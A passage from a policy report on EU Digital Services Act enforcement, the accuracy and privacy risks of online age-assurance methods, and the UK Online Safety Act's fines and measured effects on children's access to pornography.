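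The Commission tried to resolve this in guidelines published in July 2025. They recommend that platforms make children's accounts private by default, switch off autoplay and late-night notifications, and prevent strangers from adding children to groups. They also recommend matching the age check to the risk. Pornography and gambling sites should use age verification, which relies on a trusted record such as an identity document, while age estimation may be enough for medium-risk services. Asking users to declare their own age is not enough for either. The guidelines also allow for national minimum ages for social media. The Commission has developed an app that people can use to prove their age.

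The guidelines are not binding, and a platform can try to show that other measures work just as well. In practice, the Commission is using the guidelines as a benchmark, according to Sarah K's (2026) review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*.

### Fines, commitments and preliminary findings

DSA cases can end in different ways, and news reports often blur the difference. A preliminary finding is an accusation. The company can read the Commission's file and reply, and it owes nothing at that point. The Commission can then issue a non-compliance decision, usually with a fine, or accept commitments from the company and make them legally binding. The Commission had issued three fines by July 2026:

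| Company | Case opened | Fined | Amount | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading blue checkmarks; poor advertising archive; obstacles to researchers |
| Temu | October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate assessment and mitigation of the same risk |

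The blue checkmark once showed that Twitter had verified an account, but X had sold it to anyone who paid. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission considered this a deceptive design that exposed users to impersonation scams. X's terms also barred researchers from collecting public posts automatically. The decision did not cover X's handling of illegal content, which the Commission was still investigating.

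The Temu decision was the first to punish a company for a bad risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission paid a testing organisation to buy products on Temu, and a "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu called the fine disproportionate. It said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems, according to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026). Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026) reports that AliExpress plans to appeal its own fine.

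A fined company must also submit a plan for ending the breach. A board of national regulators comments on the plan, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 and backed Temu's in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). A month later, the Commission issued new preliminary findings that Temu was still doing too little to keep illegal products off the site. The fine concerned Temu's assessment and the new findings concern its safeguards, so a company that fixes what it was fined for can still face a second case.

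Platforms' commitments have produced the clearest changes so far. In 2024 TikTok permanently withdrew a rewards programme from the EU, less than four months after the Commission opened a case about its addictive effects. TikTok later agreed to improve its advertising archive.

Meta's commitments followed preliminary findings of October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard to report illegal content or to appeal. Meta denied breaking the law. The Commission made the commitments binding on November 30, 2026, and gave Meta four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20, and that Meta will drop messages suggesting they consult a lawyer first. It also says that people who appeal will get a text box for their arguments and can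 attach up to three files.

Three days later the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that these ads had been seen billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk "remained largely unchanged" over four annual assessments. The Commission wants Meta to check who its advertisers are, among other measures. Because Meta earns money from the ads, a serious remedy could cost it more than a better reporting form does.

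Most of the other preliminary findings of 2026 concern children or design:

- **TikTok.** In February the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In November it objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's main feed, a finding that TikTok called "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).
- **Meta.** The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". It has also challenged the two services' addictive features.
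- **Pornography sites.** Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos relied on visitors to declare their own age. The Commission found that this, along with warnings and blurred pages, did little to keep children out.

### Slow cases and thin paperwork

Enforcement has been slow. The X case took almost two years to reach a fine, although the breaches were public. Meta's deadline for a simpler reporting form falls almost three years after its case opened. The Commission took 31 months to reach even preliminary findings on scam ads, and users may have lost a lot of money to scammers in that time. The fines have also been far below the maximum. Temu's was about 0.4% of the 2024 revenue of its parent company, PDD Holdings.

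The Commission's defenders can reply that these are the first cases under a new law, and that companies will challenge any weak decision in court. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reports that the Commission took the early stage of enforcement into account when it set AliExpress's fine, so later fines could be higher. The defense that the law is new will be less convincing if urgent cases also take years. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks what Europe can expect in contested cases if it fails to enforce the law over sexual images of children, which X's chatbot Grok produced in large numbers.

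The other common complaint is that companies comply mostly on paper. ECNL (2026), a civil-society group, found that TikTok had rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without publishing the analysis behind the rating. *From First to Second Iteration*, by two other groups, Liberties and EPD, compares the first and second rounds of reports on elections and finds no substantive improvement. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the national regulators' first joint report on systemic risks, calling it largely a descriptive compilation.

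The most damaging evidence comes from US lawsuits. Chapman and Steinberg compared the assessments that Meta and TikTok published in Europe with internal documents released in American courts. The European reports list safety tools such as screen-time limits and reminders to take a break. According to the internal documents, often fewer than 2% of minors used such tools. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. TikTok's managers initially required that new screen-time tools cut usage by no more than 5%. Plaintiffs chose many of the public documents, so these may not be representative. Still, the companies clearly had the numbers to judge their safeguards and left them out of the assessments.

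The Temu and AliExpress decisions are a partial answer, because they show that a vague assessment can now cost a company hundreds of millions of euros. What happens after a fine is less certain. The board of national regulators thought parts of X's plan were insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it. AliExpress had already made binding commitments in June 2025, but the Commission later found that they lacked measurable targets and outside checks. Requiring companies to publish how many people use each safety tool, and what effect it has, would make this kind of evasion much harder.

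### The American objection

The US government complains that the DSA does too much. In July 2025 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report calling it a "foreign censorship threat". They argued that platforms prefer a single set of rules worldwide, so European pressure also leads them to remove Americans' posts. Their examples included a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

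The dispute grew after the X fine, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio called an attack on the American people. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA; the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German trusted flagger. In September 2026 the US government said it would join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine in court, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

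The Commission replies that the DSA applies equally to every company operating in the EU and does not itself make any speech illegal. The three fines support this. Chinese marketplaces received €750 million of the €870 million in fines, and X was fined over checkmarks, advertising records and research access. None of the fines was for leaving up a lawful post. The DSA also gives users ways to challenge a removal, which American law does not require.

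The objection is stronger for cases the Commission has yet to decide. Companies must reduce risks to "civic discourse", and lawful posts can create those risks. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of turnover may remove too much. Officials can also use the law as a threat. In August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Breton published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under the DSA and warning about harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, and he resigned the following month. The letter did not lead to a fine, but a less defiant owner might have cancelled the interview.

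## How age checks work, and where they fail

A service that must protect children has to know which of its users are children. Age assurance means any method of finding out a user's age or age range. The methods differ in how often they are wrong and in who holds information about the user.

### Declarations, documents and account records

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth or ticks a box and the service stores the answer. No outside company learns anything, but nobody checks the answer. A child can pass by entering an earlier birth year, which is why the European Commission's guidelines reject the method even for medium-risk services.

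A document check requires much more from the user, who photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. Software reads the date of birth, looks for signs of forgery, and checks whether the selfie matches the photo on the document. An outside vendor usually does this and may tell the service only whether the user is old enough. But the vendor sees the user's name, face, date of birth and document number, and often a home address. How long it keeps this information depends on its settings, its contract with the service and local law.

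Banks and mobile networks already hold records of their customers' ages. In a bank check, the user logs in to their bank and lets it confirm they are over 18. The service gets a yes or no, though the bank may learn that its customer is taking an age check. In a mobile check, the vendor sends the user's number to the network, which reports whether it lists the account as an adult's. Neither check needs a new copy of an identity document. But a child whose phone contract is in a parent's name may count as an adult, and an adult without a suitable account can't use these checks.

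### Estimates, inferences and signals from the device

Facial age estimation needs no document. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part D* (2025), which reports on a trial funded by the Australian government, describes four steps: the user takes a selfie, a model trained on many faces analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure, the service receives an age estimate or just a yes or no, and the vendor deletes the picture. Unlike face recognition, the software does not try to identify the person.

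Some vendors run the model on the user's phone, so the picture never leaves the device. Others send the picture to a server, and the user has to trust them to delete it. Most vendors in the trial said they kept no images. Meta uses face estimation mainly when someone tries to change their date of birth, while Snap uses it at points such as account creation.

Age inference estimates a person's age from other facts about them. In *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026), Andy Lulham of the vendor Verifymy describes one version. Verifymy takes an email address and checks where its owner has used it before, such as with a mortgage provider or a utility company. It doesn't read the emails, but it does learn something about the person's history. The method should work well for a 40-year-old with a mortgage and badly for an 18-year-old with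 a new email address.

A platform can also infer age from behaviour, such as what a user watches and who their friends are, and some AI companies now infer it from users' conversations. The platform already holds this data, so no vendor has to see it. But the platform has to profile adults as well as children to tell them apart.

Finally, an operating system or app store can establish a user's age once and share an age range with apps. That age range is only as reliable as the original check. anoni.net's *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026) explains that under a Californian law, AB 1043, the operating system passes on whatever age range the account holder entered. This is still self-declaration, although a parent setting up a child's phone may be more truthful than the child. Singapore's rules are stricter, and since April 2026 five app stores there have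 had to establish whether each user is under 18, using methods that range from the national digital identity to face or voice estimation. In both systems the device maker or store holds the age record, and users don't need to show a document to each app.

### How accurate face estimates are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing public test of age-estimation software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about 11 million photos from visa, immigration, border and police files. By the August 2025 update, it had results for 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 in photos taken at immigration offices, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

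An error of two or three years doesn't matter much if the user is 45, but it makes the software unreliable for anyone close to the age limit. Services therefore often set a pass mark, called a buffer age, above the legal age. Anyone the software puts below the pass mark has to take another kind of check. British shops do the same when they ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are at least 18.

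Hanaoka and colleagues measured how many people of each age would pass an age check with a threshold of 25 or 28. Of the four algorithms below, Idemia's let through the fewest 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, AIlu's let through the most, and Ondato's was the median of all 33 algorithms.

| Algorithm | Age 14, mark 25 | Age 17, mark 25 | Age 18, mark 25 | Age 20, mark 25 | Age 17, mark 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
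| Idemia (002) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Yoti (003) | 1.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 1.9% |
| Ondato (001) | 1.5% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.8% | 1.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 24.6% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% | 26.3% |

The choice of vendor matters a great deal. The table also shows that a buffer stops many young adults. On a site for over-18s, Idemia's algorithm would stop 98% of 17-year-olds, but also 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds. Those adults would need a second check, often with a document, so face estimation is much more likely to spare older adults than young ones from showing ID.

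Age-estimation software is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's May 2026 results, the lowest rate of wrong passes was 1.7% when the pass mark was set at age 25, and that gaps between demographic groups were shrinking.

### Australia's trial without a buffer

The Australian trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. Its face-estimation tests, mostly on school students, show what happens when the pass mark is the legal age itself. Six vendors' systems had to decide whether people were at least 16:

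| True age | Under 13 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as 16 or over | 25% | 38% | 59% | 73% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

The systems accepted nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds and wrongly rejected 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds. (These figures come from the trial's table; the text beside it gives lower rejection rates, 8.5% and 2.6%.) The Age Check Certification Scheme left out two vendors that did consistently badly at this age limit, and including them would have made the results worse.

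The trial's proposed solution is a buffer of two or three years above the age limit. It found that wrong passes became rare at an estimated age of 19 or 20 for a limit of 16, and 21 or 22 for a limit of 18. NIST's results suggest that 21 or 22 is optimistic, since the median algorithm it tested still passed 8% of 17-year-olds when the mark was set at 25. A buffer is also harder to use for a limit of 16 than for 18, because many of the people sent to a second check will be 16 or 17 and, according to the trial, younger users are less likely to have official ID.

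The Australian Government presented the trial as proof that age assurance is "practical and achievable". Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group whose chair had resigned from the trial's advisory board, argued that the trial's own evidence contradicted some of its claims. The government's description is fair if a service uses face estimation as a first filter, to separate most 12-year-olds from most 25-year-olds, but it is hard to defend if the service relies on a face scan alone to enforce a minimum age of 16.

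### Who gets the wrong answer

Errors also vary between groups. NIST uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reported average errors ranging from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. Differences near the age limit can be much larger. With a pass mark of 25, one algorithm from Innovatrics let through about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 1.4% of those born in East Asia, and none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Most algorithms passed more under-age girls than boys.

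If age-estimation software tends to overestimate a group's ages, more of that group's children get in and fewer of its adults have to show ID. Underestimating a group's ages has the opposite effect. An accuracy figure for the whole population can hide both kinds of unfairness.

In the Australian trial, the average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. The trial's report called this difference acceptable under a rule of thumb from American employment law, which tolerates differences of up to 20% between groups. But the trial tested far fewer people with dark skin, and it had too few First Nations participants to draw a firm conclusion about them. The report also noted more wrong passes among people with darker skin.

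Picture quality also affects accuracy. In the August 2025 results, Yoti's newest algorithm was off by an average of 3.3 years on photos from immigration offices and 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border crossings. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom may be closer in quality to the webcam pictures.

These figures also apply only when people show their own faces. A child can use an adult's face, document or account, present a fake image, or appear to be in a country with different rules. NIST's test leaves out such deception, so a system can score well on it and still be easy to fool. Vendors add checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and the Australian trial found that they were working on defences against faked video.

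### Error rates for a million users

A made-up example shows how these error rates add up. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them under age. Its age check wrongly passes 10% of the under-age users and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else.

| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under age | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Old enough | 855,000 | 45,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 865,000 | 135,000 | 1,000,000 |

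The check blocks nine in ten under-age users, a large improvement on a box that anyone can tick. But 45,000 of the 135,000 people it blocks, a third, are old enough to use the service. That share depends heavily on how many users are under age. If only 2% were, the same check would block 18,000 of them along with 49,000 others, so nearly three-quarters of the blocked users would be old enough. Moderation classifiers have the same problem when few posts break the rules.

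Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong result does. An adult who can't open a pornography site for an evening loses less than one who is locked out of an account with ten years of messages. Laws rarely set a numerical limit. UK law, for instance, requires checks to be "highly effective" but doesn't specify a maximum error rate.

The 45,000 people also need a way to correct the mistake, most obviously by sending in an identity document. Even a service that relies on face scans may therefore accumulate IDs from users whose ages its software got wrong.

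### The Discord and IDScan breaches

In October 2025, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, said hackers might have obtained photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. A vendor had been using the photos to review appeals about age, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, a figure Discord disputed.

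According to Fortune (2026), Discord said the breach was at 5CA, an outside company that worked on its customer support. 5CA denied that its systems were involved. The photos came from the appeals process, which is easy to overlook when a company promises that its main age check stores nothing. In a later age-check test, Discord said, users' information could be stored for up to seven days. A seven-day limit reduces how much a hacker can steal at one time but does not remove the risk.

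A much larger leak came to light in 2026, though it did not come from social-media age checks. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on September 1 that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of what it said were more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The seller had offered Krebs's own licence as a free sample.

Krebs traced the scans through the timestamps on the image files. With their permission, he looked up friends and relatives, and all nine whose licences he found had travelled on or close to the dates shown. Several had handed their licences to the car-rental company Hertz. One researcher had not rented a car, but a cannabis shop in Las Vegas had scanned his licence during the trip. IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, listed Hertz as a client and had a contract with the cannabis shop's chain. Its equipment also takes infrared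 and ultraviolet pictures, which matched the files on sale. The FBI opened an investigation the same day.

IDScan.net's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirms that someone had unauthorised access to part of its cloud system between April 4 and September 2, 2026. It doesn't give the number of people affected. The scan of Krebs's licence dated from June 2025. If it came from this breach and the company's dates are right, a copy was still in storage at least nine months after he rented the car. But the seller claimed to have been copying data for over a year. If that is true, the break-in began much earlier than IDScan believes.

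These scans took place at shop and rental counters, so the breach isn't evidence of how well online age checks protect data. But it shows how much data one vendor can accumulate when many businesses use it. The anoni.net article cites Krebs's later finding that more than twenty identity-verification companies often keep ID scans by default, and that their clients often have to pay extra to stop this. New York's new rules require companies to delete or de-identify age-check data after use, but users can't easily tell whether a vendor has complied.

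Keeping less data can also make checks less accurate. When NIST gave Idemia's software an earlier photo of the same person at a known age, the software's average error fell from about 3.0 years to 2.0, but this method requires someone to store the earlier photo.

### Proving "over 18" and nothing else

Digital tokens are meant to let people prove their age without giving every website a document. An issuer that has already checked the person's age, such as a government agency or a bank, signs a digital statement that the holder is over 18. An app on the person's phone stores the statement and sends it when a website requires proof. The website checks the signature without contacting the issuer. The website learns that the user is an adult but not their name or birthday, and the issuer doesn't learn which website the user visited.

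If someone uses the same simple signed token on two websites, the sites can tell that they have the same visitor, and an issuer that kept a copy of the token could help them identify the person. One remedy is to issue many tokens and use each only once.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the app keeps the signed credential and sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid one whose birth date makes the holder at least 18. The website can check the proof but never receives the credential or its signature, so it has nothing to match against the issuer's records. In July 2025 Google released its software for such proofs, longfellow-zk, for anyone to use. It works with existing standards for digital credentials.

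The European Commission published the first design for its age-verification app the same month. Member states can adapt the open-source code or build the function into their own digital wallets. A user proves their age once, for instance with a national electronic ID, and the app receives a batch of single-use proofs that show only that the user is over 18. The Commission planned to add zero-knowledge proofs later.

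The app would avoid much of the risk that the Discord breach exposed, because websites would have no identity documents to lose. The issuer would still have to check a document or an existing record at the start, and that step also needs protection. Critics mostly raise other objections. Digital-rights groups, including EFF, warn that such systems shut out people who lack the right documents or a suitable phone, and that easy age checks will encourage governments to require them on more of the internet. Some developers objected that the early Android version relied on a Google service to confirm that a phone was secure, which could exclude people who use Android without Google's software.

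Strong privacy also makes cheating harder to detect. The proof shows that a phone holds an adult's credential, but a child may be using the phone. If an adult lends a credential to a dozen children, a system that can't link one proof to another will struggle to notice. Designers can require a fingerprint or face scan to unlock the app, or limit how many proofs it can issue, but neither will stop a parent or older sibling who is willing to help.

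## The UK Online Safety Act

The British Parliament has voted twice to keep children off pornography sites. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to check that visitors were over 18, and the government chose the British Board of Film Classification, which rates films, to enforce the rule. The government repeatedly delayed the start. In June 2019 ministers admitted that they had failed to notify the EU of the new standards, as the law then required, and in October they abandoned the scheme. It had a large gap anyway, because it did not cover social media, where children could also find pornography.

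The government promised to pursue the same aim through a broader law. It had already proposed a duty of care for online services in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The main duties took effect in 2025, eight years after the first vote.

### What services must do

The Act covers search engines, pornography publishers and services where users can see each other's content, including foreign services that target the UK or have many users there. Ofcom, which also regulates British broadcasting and telecoms, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Like the DSA, the Act mostly regulates systems. As the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, Ofcom doesn't moderate individual posts, and what counts as a proportionate measure depends on the company's size and the risks on its service.

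The illegal-content duties have applied since March 17, 2025. Each service must assess the risk that people will use it to commit crimes on a list of priority offences, which includes terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. It must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering such material, and "swiftly take down" any illegal content it knows about. Ofcom can fine a service that acts too slowly, even if nobody sues, whereas under the e-Commerce Directive a slow host only lost its protection from liability.

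Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list suitable measures, and a company that follows them counts as complying. A company can choose other measures, but then it has to justify them itself.

The children's duties followed on July 25, 2025. Services that children are likely to use must carry out a second risk assessment and deal with two main classes of lawful but harmful material. They must prevent children of any age from encountering "primary priority" content, meaning pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children in age groups at risk of harm from "priority" content, such as bullying, hateful abuse and dangerous stunts.

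Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) explains that the Act requires age checks only from services that allow at least one kind of primary priority content. A platform that bans all such content can fall outside that requirement, although Ofcom's code recommends checks if the platform can't remove what it bans. The Act does not set a minimum age for social media, or require effective checks to enforce the minimum age of 13 that many platforms set themselves.

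### What counts as "highly effective"

Where the Act requires age assurance, the method must be "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. Under Ofcom's four criteria, it must be technically accurate, robust enough to work in real conditions and resist cheating, reliable in giving consistent results, and fair to different groups. Self-declaration can't qualify, but Ofcom lists seven methods that could: face estimation, matching a photo to an identity document, bank records, mobile-network records, credit cards, email-based estimation and digital identity services.

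The effectiveness of an age check depends heavily on how the service sets it up. Ofcom recommends a buffer age, which it calls a challenge age, and a liveness check to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. It asked 32 services how they check ages. Most of the pornography sites that used face estimation had a challenge age, but four of the five social media services that used face estimation to restrict access to adult content did not, despite the error rates that the Australian trial found without one.

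Four other social media services first inferred users' ages from their behaviour. Ofcom had left this method off its list because it doubted that such systems worked and had too little evidence that they did. It found that some of the services' systems may have missed large numbers of children, and it now wants the companies to replace or supplement these systems unless they can prove that the systems work.

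### From risk assessment to fine

AVS Group ran 18 pornography sites. Under Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act*, such a company must assess the risks its service poses to children, then adopt the measures in the code or its own alternatives and keep a written record. For pornography sites, the code recommends checking visitors' ages before they see anything.

Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025) reports that some AVS sites had no age check. Others asked visitors to upload a photo but had no liveness detection, so a child could upload a picture of an adult. Ofcom opened its investigation on July 30, 2025, five days after the duty to check ages began, and sent a formal request for information that AVS didn't answer in time. Ofcom issued a provisional decision in October and gave AVS 20 working days to reply.

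On December 3 Ofcom fined AVS £1 million over the age checks and £50,000 over the unanswered request. It also set a deadline of December 6 for adding proper checks, with a penalty of £1,000 for each day after that. AVS then added acceptable checks to all 18 sites, and its daily penalty stopped at £8,000. A separate penalty of £300 a day, for not handing over a full list of its sites, ran for the maximum 60 days and reached £18,000.

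By March 2026 AVS had still not paid the main fines, but it had good reason to add age checks to its sites. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment firms and advertisers stop working with it, but only while the site is breaking its duties. Adding the checks removed that risk without AVS having to pay the fines.

Other cases took longer. Ofcom opened an investigation into the site Xgroovy in September 2025. A year later, it fined the site's provider £730,000. Ofcom (2026) reported that by then the site had introduced age checks and later blocked UK visitors. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy[dot]com's compliance* (2025) shows that part of the delay came from an information request that Ofcom had to send twice.

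### Who pays

In October 2026 Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee in writing that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, and together they paid £135,000, about 2% of the total.

Griffiths said that Ofcom had started with small services that posed particular risks, and that the vast majority of these were overseas. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find the company's owners and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places that require them to disclose very little.

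The letter proposes several changes to the court orders that Ofcom can seek against a site:

- A court could order blocking or a loss of payment services solely because a company had not paid its fine.
- Ofcom could get an order in advance against a site that has blocked UK users or gone offline but could easily return.
- Ofcom could seek an interim order in urgent cases once it had grounds to suspect a breach, instead of having to show that one was likely.
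- One order could extend to mirror sites without a new court hearing.

Griffiths also suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself, because even an improved court process would be slow.

The 2% figure understates the Act's effect. By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had added age checks or blocked UK users. But a company with no British assets can still profit from visitors whose ages it hasn't checked until Ofcom investigates it, then comply and ignore the fine. The first change on Ofcom's list would make that strategy much riskier.

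Griffiths expects larger companies to pay, though Ofcom has yet to test this on the biggest platforms. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, could be a test. Pornhub introduced age checks in July 2025 and stopped accepting new UK registrations the following February. According to *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks* (Figueiredo, 2026), it planned in May to readmit unregistered users who had verified their age through Apple's device-level checks. Ofcom responded that the legal duty stays with the site, whatever Apple does. On September 23, Ofcom (2026) announced an investigation into whether Aylo had met its duties, but it has not reported a finding.

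### X's reports on hate and terror content

Ofcom began reviewing how the largest platforms handle reports of illegal hate and terrorist content after the 2025 attack on a synagogue in Manchester. X agreed to meet targets for reviewing such reports faster and to send Ofcom quarterly figures. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X's first figures met the targets, but that Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled the material.

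A company can meet a speed target and still make the wrong decision. Given how little hate speech the old Twitter removed, independent checks of X's decisions would be more useful than data on its response times. Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026 over images made with the chatbot Grok, and is now deciding whether X has met its illegal-content duties. Ofcom also found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, which has since changed its systems to block them from seeing it.

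### What changed after July 2025

Most of the evidence on the Act's effects comes from Ofcom, which has an interest in showing that the law works but has published some unflattering results.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | How Ofcom measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 pornography sites with age checks | 41 (August 2025) | 64 (June 2026) | Traffic rankings from the analytics firm Similarweb, plus manual checks |
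| Daily UK users of VPN phone apps | 1.2 million (before July 25, 2025) | 2.2 million (latest estimate, May 2026) | Similarweb estimates |
| 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% (spring 2025) | 73% (late 2025) | Online surveys of 1,396 and 1,625 children |
| 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled something online that upset or scared them | 29% (spring 2025) | 24% (late 2025) | The same survey programme |

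Age checks are now common on large pornography sites but much less so on small ones. All of the ten most popular sites have them. Of the top 100, 36 don't, though ten of those block UK visitors. Across Ofcom's 32 services, users completed 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, up from 3 million in the first half. By April 2026, about 90% of high-traffic pornography sites had checks, compared with no more than a quarter of low-traffic ones.

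The cost of the checks doesn't explain much of this gap, since the median among providers was about 6 pence per check. Losing visitors matters more. Similarweb estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third between spring 2025 and January 2026. Traffic fell sharply at sites that added checks, while ten of 17 sites without checks grew, one from almost 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. A site that obeys the law can therefore lose business to one that doesn't. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has declined as sites without them have climbed the rankings.

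Some of the missing visitors were probably using VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. Similarweb doesn't count people who turned on a VPN before they started browsing, so the true fall in visits may be smaller. The Independent's *Here’s what happened when porn sites introduced UK age checks* reported an earlier Ofcom estimate of VPN use, which peaked at 1.4 million daily users and then declined. Ofcom's newer estimate is higher and doesn't show use returning to normal.

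These figures don't show how many VPN users are children. In a March 2026 survey of 2,167 children aged 11 to 17, a quarter said they had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Children may be reluctant to admit this to a researcher, so the real share could be higher.

The best evidence on children and pornography comes from tracking software that Ofcom had installed on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14. The software recorded each child's activity for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% opened a pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, while the other half reached sites with freely accessible pornography. Of all visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met an age check. Many children found pornography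 sites through search engines, which the Act does not require to check ages.

Five children who visited pornography sites had also taken part in an earlier round, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before, including a 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub and now tried 25 others. Five children are too few to generalise from, but their behaviour, like the traffic data, indicates that the checks work on the sites that have them and that determined users look elsewhere.

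Social media shows less sign of improvement. The share of children who recalled harmful content rose by three points, which could easily be chance. The fall in upsetting experiences is more encouraging. Both results depend on children's memory, and the second survey took place only four months after the duties began. Ofcom suggests possible reasons for the lack of change, including platforms mistaking children for adults, weak moderation, and feeds that still recommend harmful posts. According to a summary by the campaign group CARE, *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026), YouTube and TikTok told Ofcom that their feeds were already safe.

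Children's charities view the Act more favourably. *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026) finds some evidence of positive change, and the 5Rights Foundation's *UK's Protection of Children Code* says children have noticed the difference. In research published by Ofcom (2025), 58% of parents believed the measures were already making children safer, but in a survey that October only 9% said their own children had come across less inappropriate content.

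### Small forums

Some hobby forums have left as well as pornography sites. Several closed or threatened to close before the illegal-content duties began in March 2025, because their volunteer operators feared the paperwork and the fines. The Hamster Forum shut down and became enough of a symbol that the law firm Linklaters put hamsters in the title of its review, *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1*. The operator of London Fixed Gear and Single Speed, a cycling forum, also announced its closure, but the forum survived under new management.

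Nobody has published a reliable count of these closures, and some well-known cases shouldn't be included. The image-hosting site Imgur, for example, blocked UK users in September 2025 while the data-protection regulator was investigating its parent company under a different law. Ofcom would say that the duties are proportionate, so a small forum needs only a short assessment and a few basic measures. That is probably true of a hamster forum, but the volunteer who runs it has to read long guidance to find this out, and gets nothing in return for accepting even a small legal risk.

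### Free expression and privacy

Earlier drafts of the Act would have made the largest platforms deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults. The government removed those duties in 2022 after critics said that companies would delete lawful speech. Under the Act's duties to protect children, a service that relies on age inference must treat users as children until it has determined that they are adults, even if they say they are over 18. Adults who refuse a check may therefore see the children's version of a site and still lose access to lawful material.

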